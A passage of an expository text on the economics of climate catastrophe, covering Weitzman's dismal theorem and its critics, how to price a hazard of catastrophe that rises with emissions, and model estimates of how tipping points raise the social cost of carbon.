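Millner nevertheless thinks the bound is a weak defence. In his model it keeps rising with time and reaches 10°C after 400 years. The critics also assume that some consumption survives at any finite temperature, even, he points out, an average temperature at which blood boils. If consumption instead falls to zero at some finite temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature brings the infinity back, at least when η is 1 or more. Weitzman similarly argued that even with a firm bound on warming, nobody knows how much damage to expect near it.

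### Would ruin be infinitely bad?

The average can still be finite when the tail is fat. Nordhaus illustrates this with a building code. Suppose that allowing for the worst earthquake in a century means building at least 100 metres from a fault. If allowing for rarer and rarer earthquakes increases the distance a lot but it eventually levels off, the tail is important but there is still a best distance. He calls this weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, 1,000 metres and beyond, there is no best distance, and he calls this strong tail dominance. In the power-law table, dominance is weak at a = 1.1 and strong at a = 1.

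In Nordhaus's analysis, the dismal theorem holds only if marginal utility rises without limit as consumption nears zero and the probability of near-zero consumption falls slowly enough. Suppose 1/C follows the power law. At η = 2, marginal utility is 1/C², and its average is a/(a − 2), which is 3 at a = 3 and infinite only if a is 2 or less. Weitzman's assumption is much stronger, because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption. A power law for consumption gives its logarithm only an exponential tail.

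To see which is more realistic, Nordhaus studied past economic collapses, including ten-year falls in output per head across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates of the exponent ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, and he concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem. This is useful evidence against a very fat tail, but the lowest estimates are only just above 2. Most of the countries in his data could also trade with, or get aid from, countries that had not collapsed, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

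Nordhaus also finds the utility function implausible for extreme cases. It implies that the world should pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid that would leave people with nothing, however small the chance of a collision. Weitzman agreed that real willingness to pay is finite, but replied that the finite figure depends on exactly how one removes the infinity. He also pointed out that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own model. In response to the objection that the theorem would apply to many other risks too, he named about half a dozen, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He said each might need its own rough analysis, but that this was no reason to ignore the theorem for climate change.

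Robert Pindyck capped marginal utility in calculations published in 2011 and found, as Millner reports, that people may prefer the fat-tailed risk to the thin-tailed one, depending on how high the cap is. Weitzman's table shows how this can happen. At 700 ppm, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 29 percent under the thin-tailed curve and 25 percent under the fat-tailed one. If outcomes beyond 5°C were no worse than 5°C itself, the thin-tailed risk would be worse. A large enough chance of outcomes that are very bad but not extreme can therefore justify a strict policy, even without a fat tail.

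Millner considers the utility function the theorem's real weak point. He suggests one whose marginal utility is proportional to

(ν + C/η)^(−η)

where ν is a positive constant that keeps marginal utility finite when consumption is zero. At η = 2 and ν = 0.001, an extra dollar is worth about 250,000 times as much to people with nothing as it is today. At ν = 1 it is worth only 2.25 times as much. In Millner's own calculation, with η = 4, M falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, and changes little after that. Because utility is now bounded, the ranking of policies also no longer depends on events of vanishingly small probability.

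This solves the mathematical problem, but someone still has to choose ν. Many people would think an extra dollar is worth far more than 2.25 times as much in a ruined world, and a smaller ν makes M sensitive to the tail again. Millner also shows that if people differ in their aversion to risk, society's total utility can be unbounded even when each person's is bounded. He objects that Weitzman's model tracks average welfare but not the number of people alive, which a catastrophe could change drastically. A utility function for consumption also can't settle how to value human extinction.

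### What one more tonne does to the tail

A carbon tax is based on the expected damage from one more tonne of emissions, which can be finite even when the total expected loss is infinite. Let X be a loss that follows the power law with a = 1, and let e be emissions in tonnes.

- Suppose the total loss is X + 40e dollars, where X is the loss from asteroids, which emissions do not affect. The expected total is infinite, but each tonne adds 40 dollars, so the right tax is 40 dollars.
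- Suppose instead that the total loss is e × X dollars, because emissions make the catastrophe larger. The right tax is then the average of X, which is 7.9 dollars with a cap of a thousand, 14.8 dollars with a cap of a million, and infinite with no cap.

The dismal theorem does not determine which case applies because, as Nordhaus observes, it contains no policy. M is the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, and does not directly put a value on a tonne of carbon dioxide.

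Even an infinite M may call for only modest action. Horowitz and Lange, and separately Larry Karp, argued in 2009 that an infinite M implies only that society should save something for the future. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that people in the future will have nothing, and otherwise they will consume as much as we do. At η = 2 and β = 1, the first unit saved for them is infinitely valuable, but once they are sure to have something, the value of saving more drops quickly. The best amount to save is about 13 percent of today's consumption, or about 0.6 percent if the chance is one in a million.

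Millner replies that this assumes a safe way to send consumption into the future. Cutting emissions only makes disaster less likely, so the tail may still be too fat afterwards. To find out when that happens, he supposes that the probability density of warming T falls like 1/Tᵍ at high temperatures and that consumption falls like 1/T^γ. The expected benefit of further cuts is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

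At η = 2, the benefit is therefore finite only if g exceeds 1 + γ. Weitzman's fat-tailed curve has a g of about 4, so the benefit is finite in DICE, where γ is 2, but infinite with the steeper damage that Weitzman estimated in 2010, where γ is about 6.7. Weitzman said in his 2011 article that a fat tail for temperature is not enough without severe damage at high temperatures. With DICE's damage function, warming of 10°C two centuries from now would cost 19 percent of output, equivalent to annual growth of 1.9 percent instead of 2. With damage that mild, extreme warming hardly affects policy, however fat the tail.

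If deeper cuts thin the tail enough, the benefit may be infinite up to some level of abatement and finite beyond it. The best policy then lies beyond that level, which is the minimum abatement needed before the calculation can give a sensible tax. If no cut thins the tail enough, the calculation implies spending everything, so it can't be used to set either a tax or a limit.

### Concentration limits as insurance

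Weitzman concluded that the main reason to limit greenhouse gas concentrations is to insure against catastrophic warming. He criticized standard economic models whose best policies let carbon dioxide approach 700 ppm, more than twice its highest level in the 800,000 years before industrialization. Under his fat-tailed probability distribution, holding greenhouse gases to 500 ppm instead of 700 ppm cuts the chance of at least 10°C of warming from 3.2 percent to 0.8 percent.

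In his reply to Nordhaus he compared the choice to fire insurance. If two equally credible experts disagree about whether your house needs full cover or none, you shouldn't toss a coin, because one mistake would be much worse than the other. Under the power law, someone who thinks a is equally likely to be 3 or 1 must average expected losses of 1.5 and infinity, which gives infinity. But the average is still infinite if the chance that a = 1 is one in a billion, so without some cap on losses, even a far-fetched model would determine policy if its tail were fat enough.

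Nordhaus preferred to tighten policy gradually and correct course as scientists learn more. Weitzman doubted there would be time, since about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit remains in the air after a century and about 20 percent after a thousand years. He also wanted research on geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight back into space, as an emergency way to cool the planet.

He did not derive a concentration limit, and admitted that it could be hard to value the difference between 500 and 600 ppm in an analysis with fat tails. A limit based on an acceptable probability is still easier to set than a tax based on an average. In his table, keeping the chance of at least 10°C of warming below 1 percent requires a limit of about 500 ppm if the tail is fat and 800 ppm if it is thin. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on λ or on the damage at 10°C. The regulator still has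 to choose the acceptable probability and weigh it against the cost of staying below the limit.

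## Pricing a risk of catastrophe that grows with emissions

A regulator can price the risk of crossing a threshold without knowing where the threshold is. The uncertainty can even make pricing easier, because the regulator can price the small increase in probability from each tonne instead of a single sudden jump in damage.

### How a hidden threshold smooths the damage

In the river example, the plant's marginal abatement cost is 100 − e dollars and the fishery makes 6,000 dollars a year. If all the fish die at once when emissions pass a known threshold of 40 tonnes, the tonne that crosses it does 6,000 dollars of harm and every other tonne does none.

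Suppose that the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 100 tonnes, with every level equally likely, and that the plant must choose its emissions once and for all. Each tonne adds one percentage point to the chance of losing the fishery, so expected marginal damage is 60 dollars at every level of emissions. A tax of 60 dollars per tonne cuts emissions to 40 tonnes, where abatement costs 1,800 dollars and the expected loss is 2,400. The total of 4,200 dollars is the lowest possible. It rises to 4,250 at 30 or 50 tonnes, 5,000 at zero and 6,000 at 100.

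This works because the uncertainty is so wide. If biologists know the threshold is between 55 and 65 tonnes, each tonne in that range does 600 dollars of expected harm and tonnes outside it do none. A regulator who starts at 100 tonnes will again measure no marginal damage and set no tax, although limiting emissions to 55 tonnes would cost only about 1,000 dollars and would be certain to save the fishery.

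The early model of catastrophic pollution in Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976) has the same difficulty. In it, a society uses nuclear power and accumulates radioactive waste. If the waste exceeds an uncertain critical level, people are as badly off as if they consumed nothing, until the waste falls again. The probability of catastrophe first rises faster and faster as waste builds up. Past the most likely critical level, each further unit of waste adds less to the probability than the one before, so cleaning up a little may not be worth the cost. There can then be two equilibria, one with more consumption and more waste than the other, and planners may have to compare total welfare along the path to each. In some cases there is no equilibrium.

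### The basic arithmetic

For a single possible catastrophe, the price of a tonne is

price = increase in probability per tonne × loss

Suppose a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raise the chance of a 100-trillion-dollar loss by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. That adds 10 billion dollars of expected damage, or 10 dollars a tonne. The figure is the same whether the chance rises from 1 percent to 1.01 percent or from 50 percent to 50.01 percent.

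The right price is 100 dollars if the true increase is 0.1 percentage points, and one dollar if it is 0.001. A tenfold error in the probability therefore makes the price wrong by the same factor, and nobody can measure such small changes in the chance of something that has never happened. A regulator who thinks the three figures equally likely should charge the average of the three prices, 37 dollars, nearly all of which comes from the highest figure.

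### Three parts of the price

Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, each tonne emitted adds to the risk of catastrophe year after year. Economists model this risk with a hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard is exogenous if nothing people do affects it, as with an asteroid, and endogenous if it depends on their actions, such as how much carbon they have emitted.

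The optimal tax under an endogenous hazard can be derived from the cost of one extra tonne over the next year. Suppose atmospheric carbon has settled at its optimal long-run level and the catastrophe would be a permanent shift to a worse state.

1. The tonne does ordinary damage of D dollars during the year, for example by reducing harvests.
2. It raises the hazard by h′. If the shift costs L dollars of welfare, this adds h′ × L to the expected cost.
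3. The shift has a probability h of happening this year anyway. If it does, the tonne will go on doing damage in a poorer or hotter world, at a total cost of S. This adds h × S.
4. If the shift does not happen, the tonne still has its original cost τ at the end of the year, less the discount rate r and the share k of the carbon that leaves the air.

Ignoring products of small rates, these add up to

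τ = D + h′L + hS + (1 − r − k − h)τ

and solving for τ gives the tax:

τ = (D + h′L + hS) / (r + k + h)

In *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend off Climate Catastrophes*, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2018) give a fuller version in which all these quantities can change over time. They call the first part of the tax conventional, the second risk-averting and the third raising the stakes. The second part charges for making the shift more likely, and the third for making it worse if it happens. In S, a dollar lost after the shift counts as more than a dollar because people will be poorer then.

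### A price of 71 dollars

In their main example, the shift permanently cuts total factor productivity (the output the world gets from given amounts of capital, labour and energy) by 20 percent. The hazard is 2.5 percent a year at the 2010 level of carbon in the air and 6.7 percent at twice that level, rising with the square of the increase in carbon. The discount rate is 1.4 percent, and 0.3 percent of the carbon leaves the air each year.

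Under the best policy, carbon eventually settles about 40 percent above its 2010 level, where the hazard is 3.2 percent. The tax is then $71.2 per tonne of carbon dioxide: $5.7 for ordinary damage, $51.9 for averting risk and $13.7 for raising the stakes.

These figures imply that the shift would cost about 450 trillion dollars, nearly eight years of world consumption. Emitting a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would raise the yearly hazard by about 0.0006 percentage points, which has an expected cost of about 2.54 dollars a year per tonne. Ordinary damage adds 28 cents and the higher stakes add 67 cents, bringing the total to 3.49 dollars a year. Dividing this by a combined rate of 4.9 percent (1.4 + 0.3 + 3.2) gives about 71 dollars per tonne.

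The table shows how the split changes with the kind of catastrophe. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Possible shift | Ordinary damage | Averting risk | Raising the stakes | Tax per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15.4 | $0 | $0 | $15.4 |
| Productivity falls 20% | $5.7 | $51.9 | $13.7 | $71.2 |
| Productivity falls 20%, hazards halved | $8.5 | $54.8 | $9.8 | $73.1 |
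| Productivity falls 10% | $4.7 | $24.2 | $12.5 | $41.5 |
| Climate sensitivity rises from 3 to 4°C | $4.1 | $2.2 | $20.2 | $26.5 |

If the shift would lower productivity, most of the tax reflects the benefit of making the shift less likely. Most of it reflects the benefit of making the shift less harmful if the shift would raise climate sensitivity, because every tonne already in the air would then cause more warming.

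The 71 dollars is not a reliable estimate of the right carbon price. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw call their calculations illustrative, and they assumed the hazards, which are very high, instead of estimating them. If the world warmed by 3°C over 50 years, the chance of a shift in that time would be 91 percent. Their model also has a constant population, no technical progress and no delay between emissions and warming. The split is more informative than the total because it shows that a tax based only on ordinary damage could leave out most of the expected harm.

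### When catastrophe risk lowers the price

The first column of the table shows that the risk of a shift lowers the tax for ordinary damage from 15.4 dollars to 5.7 dollars. The hazard appears in the denominator of the tax formula, where it acts like extra discounting, because a tonne can do ordinary damage to the old economy only until the shift happens.

If the catastrophe would end everything and nobody can affect its probability, this is the only remaining effect. Both h′ and S are zero, so the tax is D / (r + k + h). With the same ordinary damage as in the no-shift case, a hazard of 3.2 percent a year would cut the tax from 15.4 dollars to about 5.4. A lower tax is reasonable for a risk such as an asteroid strike, because there is less reason to protect a future that may never arrive.

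Emissions affect the hazard of a climate catastrophe. In *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, Clarke and Reed (1994) studied an irreversible collapse whose risk never falls as pollution rises. The risk of collapse makes people discount the future more, which encourages them to pollute, but the chance to lower that risk encourages them to cut back. The net effect on pollution is therefore ambiguous, as de Zeeuw and Zemel explain in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*. Because the hazard becomes part of the discount rate, climate policy also helps determine that rate, as Tsur and Zemel (2007) describe in *Climate change policy in a growing economy under catastrophic risks*.

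To find out when each effect is stronger, de Zeeuw and Zemel compare a doomsday with a shift that people survive. In their model, emissions E bring a yearly benefit of βE − E²/2, a stock of pollution P does yearly damage of cP²/2, and the shift permanently raises c. The illustration here uses a β of 10, a discount rate of 5 percent, a pollution decay rate of 10 percent, and a shift that raises c from 0.015 to 0.06.

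With no risk, pollution settles at 50 units. A constant 5 percent chance each year that c will jump lowers the best level to about 41, because pollution that remains when c jumps will then do four times as much damage. A constant 5 percent chance each year of doomsday instead raises the best level to about 57.

Now suppose the doomsday hazard depends on pollution but is still 5 percent when pollution is 50. The best level of pollution is then below 50 only if an extra unit at that point raises the hazard by more than about 0.13 percentage points. If the hazard is proportional to pollution, the extra unit adds 0.1 points, and the best level is still above 50. If it is proportional to the square of pollution, the extra unit adds 0.2 points, and the best level is below 50.

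Part of the reason is that doomsday destroys less when the world is already more polluted, so a planner in the model can reduce the loss by polluting more beforehand. That is a good reason to distrust the doomsday version as a guide to policy. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011) draw a similar contrast between a fishery losing its entire value and a fall in the number of fish the water can support. When people survive the shift, as in de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, the risk always makes it best to pollute less. If the hazard rises steeply enough, the best pollution level before the shift can even be lower than the best level after it.

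A constant hazard can still increase emissions if people prepare for the shift by saving. When van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw leave out ordinary damage, a constant hazard justifies no carbon tax, because cutting emissions can't make the shift less likely. But it justifies holding about 20 percent more capital to cushion the fall in productivity. The larger economy burns more fuel, and carbon in the air settles about 6 percent higher than with no risk.

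The price also falls if the shift is almost certain to come. In the 71-dollar example, the shift reduces welfare by the equivalent of about 21 trillion dollars a year. Avoiding it for good would be worth about 1,500 trillion dollars at a discount rate of 1.4 percent. But with a hazard of 3.2 percent a year, a shift avoided this year would still come in about 31 years on average, so L is only 450 trillion dollars.

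This explains why halving the hazards raises the tax slightly in the table. Each tonne adds about half as much to the hazard, but avoiding the shift is worth more because a shift avoided now is less likely to happen soon afterwards. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw also compare two hazard curves in a version without ordinary damage. In the long run, an extra tonne adds almost the same amount to the hazard on both, but the tax is 22 dollars on the curve where the hazard is 6.5 percent and 57 dollars on the one where it is 3.8 percent.

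A tenfold error in the probability therefore means a tenfold error in the price only when the hazard is small. In the 71-dollar example, with the economy and the carbon level held fixed, hazards a tenth as large would lower the risk-averting part only from 52 dollars to about 34. With hazards a hundredth as large it would be about 4.70 dollars, and with hazards a thousandth as large about 49 cents. For a catastrophe with a yearly probability far below the discount rate, the price is about as uncertain as the probability.

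### Recurring hazards and fixed thresholds

In the models discussed so far, each year carries a new risk of catastrophe, and surviving one year does not make the next any safer. Even if the world held carbon at its 2010 level, a hazard of 2.5 percent a year would produce a 71 percent chance of a shift within 50 years. The risk from waste in Cropper's nuclear model is similar, because the critical level varies randomly from one moment to the next.

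A fixed but unknown threshold is different, because people can rule out pollution levels already reached without triggering the event. Tsur and Zemel studied this kind of uncertainty in *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996). They found an interval of equilibrium pollution levels, whereas models without this uncertainty usually have just one.

The river example shows why. Suppose again that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 tonnes, but the plant can now adjust its emissions over time. It has been emitting 50 tonnes a year, and the fish are still alive. If the fish die as soon as emissions pass the threshold, 50 tonnes must be safe.

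- Cutting to 49 tonnes would cost about 50 dollars a year and make the fish no safer.
- Rising to 51 tonnes would save the plant about 50 dollars a year, but with a one-in-50 chance of killing the fish. The expected loss is about 95 dollars a year, even after counting the money that the plant would save by giving up abatement once the fish were dead.

The plant should therefore stay at 50 tonnes. By the same reasoning, it should stay at any level above about 37 tonnes that it has already reached without a catastrophe. A tax of 50 dollars will hold it at 50 tonnes. That figure comes from the plant's abatement cost, because expected marginal damage jumps from zero below 50 tonnes to 95 dollars above.

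Climate economists have applied the same idea to temperature. *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg, 2014) describes a model by Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger in which the hazard is zero at temperatures that have already proved safe. *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature* (Wiskich, 2019) assumes that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the present temperature and 6°C of warming, so the world can tip only when it reaches a new record temperature. The part of the tax that reflects the endogenous hazard falls to zero by the end of the period of peak temperature. With a recurring hazard, that part would remain as long as extra carbon raised the yearly risk.

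A fixed threshold also limits the problem of fat tails. Depending on past emissions, a finite tax can stop the temperature from rising and so reduce the risk of tipping to zero. Wiskich points out that the best tax would then be finite even if the expected damage from tipping were infinite.

Staying at a safe level is not always possible. In a second model, Cropper considered a nonrenewable resource of unknown size, such as an ore with no substitute. Every unit people extract brings them closer to running out, so they can stay at a safe level only by using none. Uncertainty about the resource's size can then make it best to use it faster than if the size were known, because people may never get to enjoy what they save.

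Delays make survival weaker evidence. Suppose the fish take ten years to die after emissions cross the threshold, and the plant has been increasing its emissions by one tonne a year. It now emits 50 tonnes, but living fish show only that 40 tonnes was safe. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 100 tonnes, so there is a one-in-six chance that the plant has already crossed it. If the fish can still recover, cutting back to 40 tonnes will save them. If they can't, cutting back achieves nothing, though going above 50 would still add to the risk.

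Wiskich compares immediate awareness of tipping with an extreme delay, in which people never find out during the simulation whether the world has tipped. Learning that it has not tipped lowers the tax, because people can rule out that severe damage has already begun. Delayed damage, unlike delayed awareness, lowers the tax, because at a 2 percent discount rate a loss 50 years after tipping counts for only 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

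Warming also lags behind emissions. In Wiskich's model, the warming from a pulse of carbon dioxide peaks after about 20 years, so the temperature can reach a new high and cross the threshold years after emissions start to fall.

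## What tipping points add to estimated carbon prices

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw calculated their 71-dollar tax from assumed hazards. Other economists have tried to tie the chance of tipping, or its consequences, more closely to climate science. In their studies, tipping points add anything from almost nothing to several times the original carbon price.

Researchers estimate carbon prices with integrated assessment models, which link the economy and the climate. Production emits carbon dioxide, some of which stays in the air and warms the planet, and a damage function converts the warming into lost output. In most of these models, damage rises smoothly with temperature and would fall again if the planet cooled. To include a tipping point, modellers add a second set of equations for the world after the shift and a chance each year of moving to that world permanently. They can then find the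 best policy after the shift and work backwards to the best tax before it. Or they can fix a path for emissions, run the model thousands of times with random tipping dates, and measure the average damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) describes tipping points as changes in large parts of the climate system that sustain themselves beyond some level of warming, such as the collapse of ice sheets or dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Nobody knows the thresholds precisely. A 2022 estimate cited in Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire* put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, between 1.4 and 8°C. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical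 to limit climate tipping risks* studies that circulation, the Amazon and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, and finds that if warming temporarily exceeds 1.5°C, the risk of tipping by 2300 rises at an increasing rate with the peak temperature.

### One shift at a time

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, added a single tipping point to Nordhaus's DICE model. The threshold is fixed but unknown, and is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C. While the planet is warming,

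chance of tipping = rise in temperature / (4.27°C − highest temperature so far)

A further 0.1°C of warming has a 3.1 percent chance of triggering a tipping point if the world has already warmed by 1°C, and a 7.9 percent chance if it has warmed by 3°C.

Without a tipping point, the optimal carbon tax in 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. It rises to $13.50 with a possible tipping point that would double climate sensitivity from 3 to 6°C, and to $14 with one that would slow the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by 75 percent. The risk of higher climate sensitivity adds relatively more to the tax later in the century, when more carbon dioxide is already in the air.

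These figures depend heavily on the assumed range for the threshold. If the upper limit is 3°C instead of 4.27°C, the tax is as high as $16.50. As the limit rises towards 9°C, the tax approaches its level without a tipping point. Lemoine and Traeger also allowed for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. Even extreme ambiguity aversion raised the 2015 tax by only another 6 percent for shifts of medium strength.

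In *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points indicates the need for strict climate policy*, Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015) derived the yearly chance of tipping from a survey of climate experts. In their model, each degree of warming above the 2000 level adds a quarter of a percentage point to that chance. If tipping happens, world output falls by 10 percent over 50 years. The chance of tipping is about 13.5 percent by 2100 and 48 percent by 2200.

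In their DSICE model, this risk raises the best initial tax from about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide to about $15. (They give prices per tonne of carbon, which are 3.67 times as high.) The higher tax delays the expected tipping date from 2214 to 2234. They also tried 32 combinations of hazard, loss and speed. Doubling the final loss roughly doubled the extra tax, and a slower transition reduced it. For a fast and severe shift, the total tax more than tripled.

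### Losses that money can't replace

Some losses, such as damage to health or to ecosystems, do not appear in market output. In *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost−benefit assessment of climate policies*, Cai, Judd and colleagues (2015) used DSICE to price a tipping point that destroys 5 percent of such non-market goods. The result depends on how easily people can replace them with things they buy. In the model,

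value of one more non-market unit = γ/(1 − γ) × (C/S)^(1/σ)

Here C is consumption of market goods, S is the supply of non-market goods, γ is the weight of non-market goods in welfare, and σ measures how easily one kind of good replaces the other. In the main case, γ is 0.02, σ is 0.5, and C starts at about ten times S.

At first, losing 5 percent of nature's services, S, is as bad as losing about 1 percent of consumption. If C quadruples while S stays the same, the loss is as bad as losing about 4 percent of consumption, because nature's services have become scarce relative to everything else. If nature's services are easier to replace, at σ = 1, the equivalent loss stays at 0.1 percent.

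The risk therefore barely changes the tax at σ = 1, raising it from $10.10 to $10.40 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At σ = 0.5, non-market goods are harder to replace, so the tax is $12.30 even without the tipping risk, and $20.50 with it. At σ = 0.4, the risk raises the tax from $17 to $93. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on σ and present their results only as an illustration of how much a small loss can matter.

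### Eight tipping points together

For *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), Dietz, Rising and colleagues found 52 papers on the economics of tipping points, 21 of which had a basis in climate physics. From these they rebuilt models of eight tipping points and combined them in one larger model, with separate damages for each country. They ran it 10,000 times on a fixed, intermediate path of emissions. Including the eight tipping points raised the average social cost of carbon from 52 to 65 dollars.

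| Tipping point | Change in average social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Release of methane frozen under the sea | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon dieback | +0.1% |
| Weaker Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Changing effect of lost snow and sea ice | −1.7% |
| All eight | +24.5% |

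More than half of the increase comes from undersea methane, which is among the least certain parts of the model. Different scenarios for the methane release gave increases from 4.1 to 49.2 percent. The other seven entries add up to about 11 percent. The figure for the Amazon is tiny because it includes only the carbon from dying trees, equal to about five years of current emissions, and not the value of the forest itself.

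Including snow and sea ice lowers the total. Melting amplifies warming less as the ice disappears, because there is less left to melt, but standard estimates of climate sensitivity assume that the amplification continues at a constant rate.

Dietz and colleagues counted only the temperature effect of a weaker Atlantic circulation, which lowers the social cost of carbon by sparing some countries damaging warming. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025), in *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake and increases the social cost of carbon*, also account for the carbon that the currents carry into the deep ocean. In a climate model, they slowed the currents by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic, and switched off the warming effect of rising carbon dioxide to isolate the role of the slowdown. The ocean then absorbed less carbon, roughly in proportion to the slowdown. Climate models project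 that the circulation will weaken by 20 to 50 percent by 2100 on an intermediate emissions path. The carbon left in the air would raise the social cost of carbon by 0.5 to 1.6 percent, about as much as the cooling lowers it.

A conference abstract by Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the effect of AMOC-induced temperature patterns on the global social cost of carbon*, reports that the temperature changes caused by a weaker Atlantic circulation still lower the social cost of carbon overall, but only because the world is cooler on average. The regional pattern of cooling and warming raises it. The net effect of temperature and carbon uptake may therefore be close to zero. Economists have yet to include the effects of a weaker circulation on rainfall and sea level, so this is not a full estimate of the harm.

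### Why the estimates differ

The table gives the main results in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. The first year of policy is 2005 in DSICE, and the other prices are for 2015 and 2020.

| Study | Effect of tipping | Price without tipping | Price with tipping | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger | Climate sensitivity doubles | $10 | $13.50 | 35% |
| Lemoine and Traeger | Removal of carbon dioxide slows by 75% | $10 | $14 | 40% |
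| Lontzek and colleagues | Output falls 10% over 50 years | $10 | $15.20 | 51% |
| Cai and colleagues | Non-market goods fall 5% at once | $12.30 | $20.50 | 67% |
| Cai and colleagues | Market and non-market goods fall 5% at once | $12.30 | $42 | 242% |
| Dietz and colleagues | Eight different effects | $52 | $64.80 | 24.5% |

The last row has the smallest percentage but adds almost 13 dollars, more than any of the first four. Its starting price is five times as high, partly because Dietz and colleagues let some climate damage slow economic growth. Percentages from models with such different starting prices are hard to compare.

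The two DSICE studies start from nearly the same model, so their differences are easier to trace. In Cai and colleagues' study, a 5 percent loss of both market and non-market goods adds about 20 dollars to the tax if non-market goods are easy to replace (σ = 1). In Lontzek and colleagues' study, a 10 percent loss of output adds 5 dollars. That loss takes 50 years to develop, while Cai and colleagues make theirs immediate. Cai and colleagues also use a higher yearly chance of tipping, about 3.3 percent at 3°C above the temperature in 1900, which is roughly six times the chance Lontzek and colleagues use. The probability of tipping by 2100 is about 60 percent in Cai and colleagues' main case, against 13.5 percent in Lontzek and colleagues' study. The lower yearly chance has better support because it comes from the expert survey, although the 10 percent loss used with it is an assumption.

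### Higher average damage or more risk?

A tipping point increases the expected damage from emissions and also makes the future less certain. Taconet, Guivarch and Pottier (2021), in *Social Cost of Carbon Under Stochastic Tipping Points*, separate the two effects by treating a tipping point as an increase in expected damage plus a risk that averages zero. They find that the increase in expected damage accounts for most of the price.

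In the utility function from Weitzman's model, η measures aversion to risk. Suppose one more tonne of emissions slightly raises a very small chance of losing part of our consumption. If people cared only about average consumption, the price would be the increase in probability times the loss. The table shows how many times higher the price is when people are averse to risk.

| Loss of consumption | η = 2 | η = 10 |
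|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 114 |

When η = 2, as in DICE, risk adds only about a tenth to the price of a 10 percent loss. Taconet and colleagues similarly find that pure risk adds little when the shift lowers productivity by less than 10 percent, and that it matters greatly only if the loss is large and people strongly dislike risk.

Lontzek and colleagues give risk a bigger role. Their extra tax grows by about 0.8 percent a year, half as fast as the ordinary tax. They compare it to an insurance premium because cutting emissions reduces the spread of outcomes as well as the average loss. But with a loss of 10 percent and an η of 2, most of the increase in their initial tax probably reflects higher average damage.

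Extreme outcomes matter more in Dietz and colleagues' model. When they raised η from 1.5 to 2, the average increase in the social cost of carbon from tipping points more than doubled, to 58 percent. The median increase was only 22 percent, so a few very bad runs produced most of the change.

In the usual utility function, a higher η also makes people care less about descendants who will probably be richer, which lowers the carbon price. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017), the working paper behind Cai and Lontzek's 2019 article, avoids this by using Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate aversion to risk from the willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later. It also makes long-run economic growth uncertain. In another version of DSICE, a change in attitudes to risk together with five interacting tipping points raised the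 price nearly eightfold, from 15 to 116 dollars, so the increase can't be attributed to tipping points alone.

### What the models leave out

The strongest published criticism concerns damages. In *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2022) disputed Dietz and colleagues' finding that tipping points reduce consumption per head by about 1.4 percent at 6°C of warming. The Earth was last that warm about 40 million years ago. Timothy Lenton had worked on both of the 2015 DSICE studies.

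In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answered that the 1.4 percent is only the extra loss from tipping points, on top of much larger damage from warming itself. They agreed that their estimates were probably too low. The reply clarifies the figure, but the damage curve still looks too flat, since doubling warming from 3 to 6°C raises the extra loss only from about 1 percent to 1.4 percent.

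Researchers also disagree about whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate. A 1 percent cut in the level leaves output 1 percent lower each year, but a one-point cut in growth leaves it about 39 percent lower after 50 years. Dietz and colleagues' main estimate weights the two possibilities equally. If all the damage fell on growth, the social cost of carbon would be thousands of dollars, and tipping points would add 87 percent to it. In their reply, they say the latest evidence does not support that extreme.

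Their model also leaves out some tipping points, such as dieback of the northern forests, and 12 of the 56 possible interactions between the eight tipping points it covers. The interactions it does include roughly cancel out. But Gernot Wagner, who co-wrote the study, told Inside Climate News (*New Research Explores the Costs of Climate Tipping Points*) that a couple of tipping points that amplify each other could double or triple the estimates.

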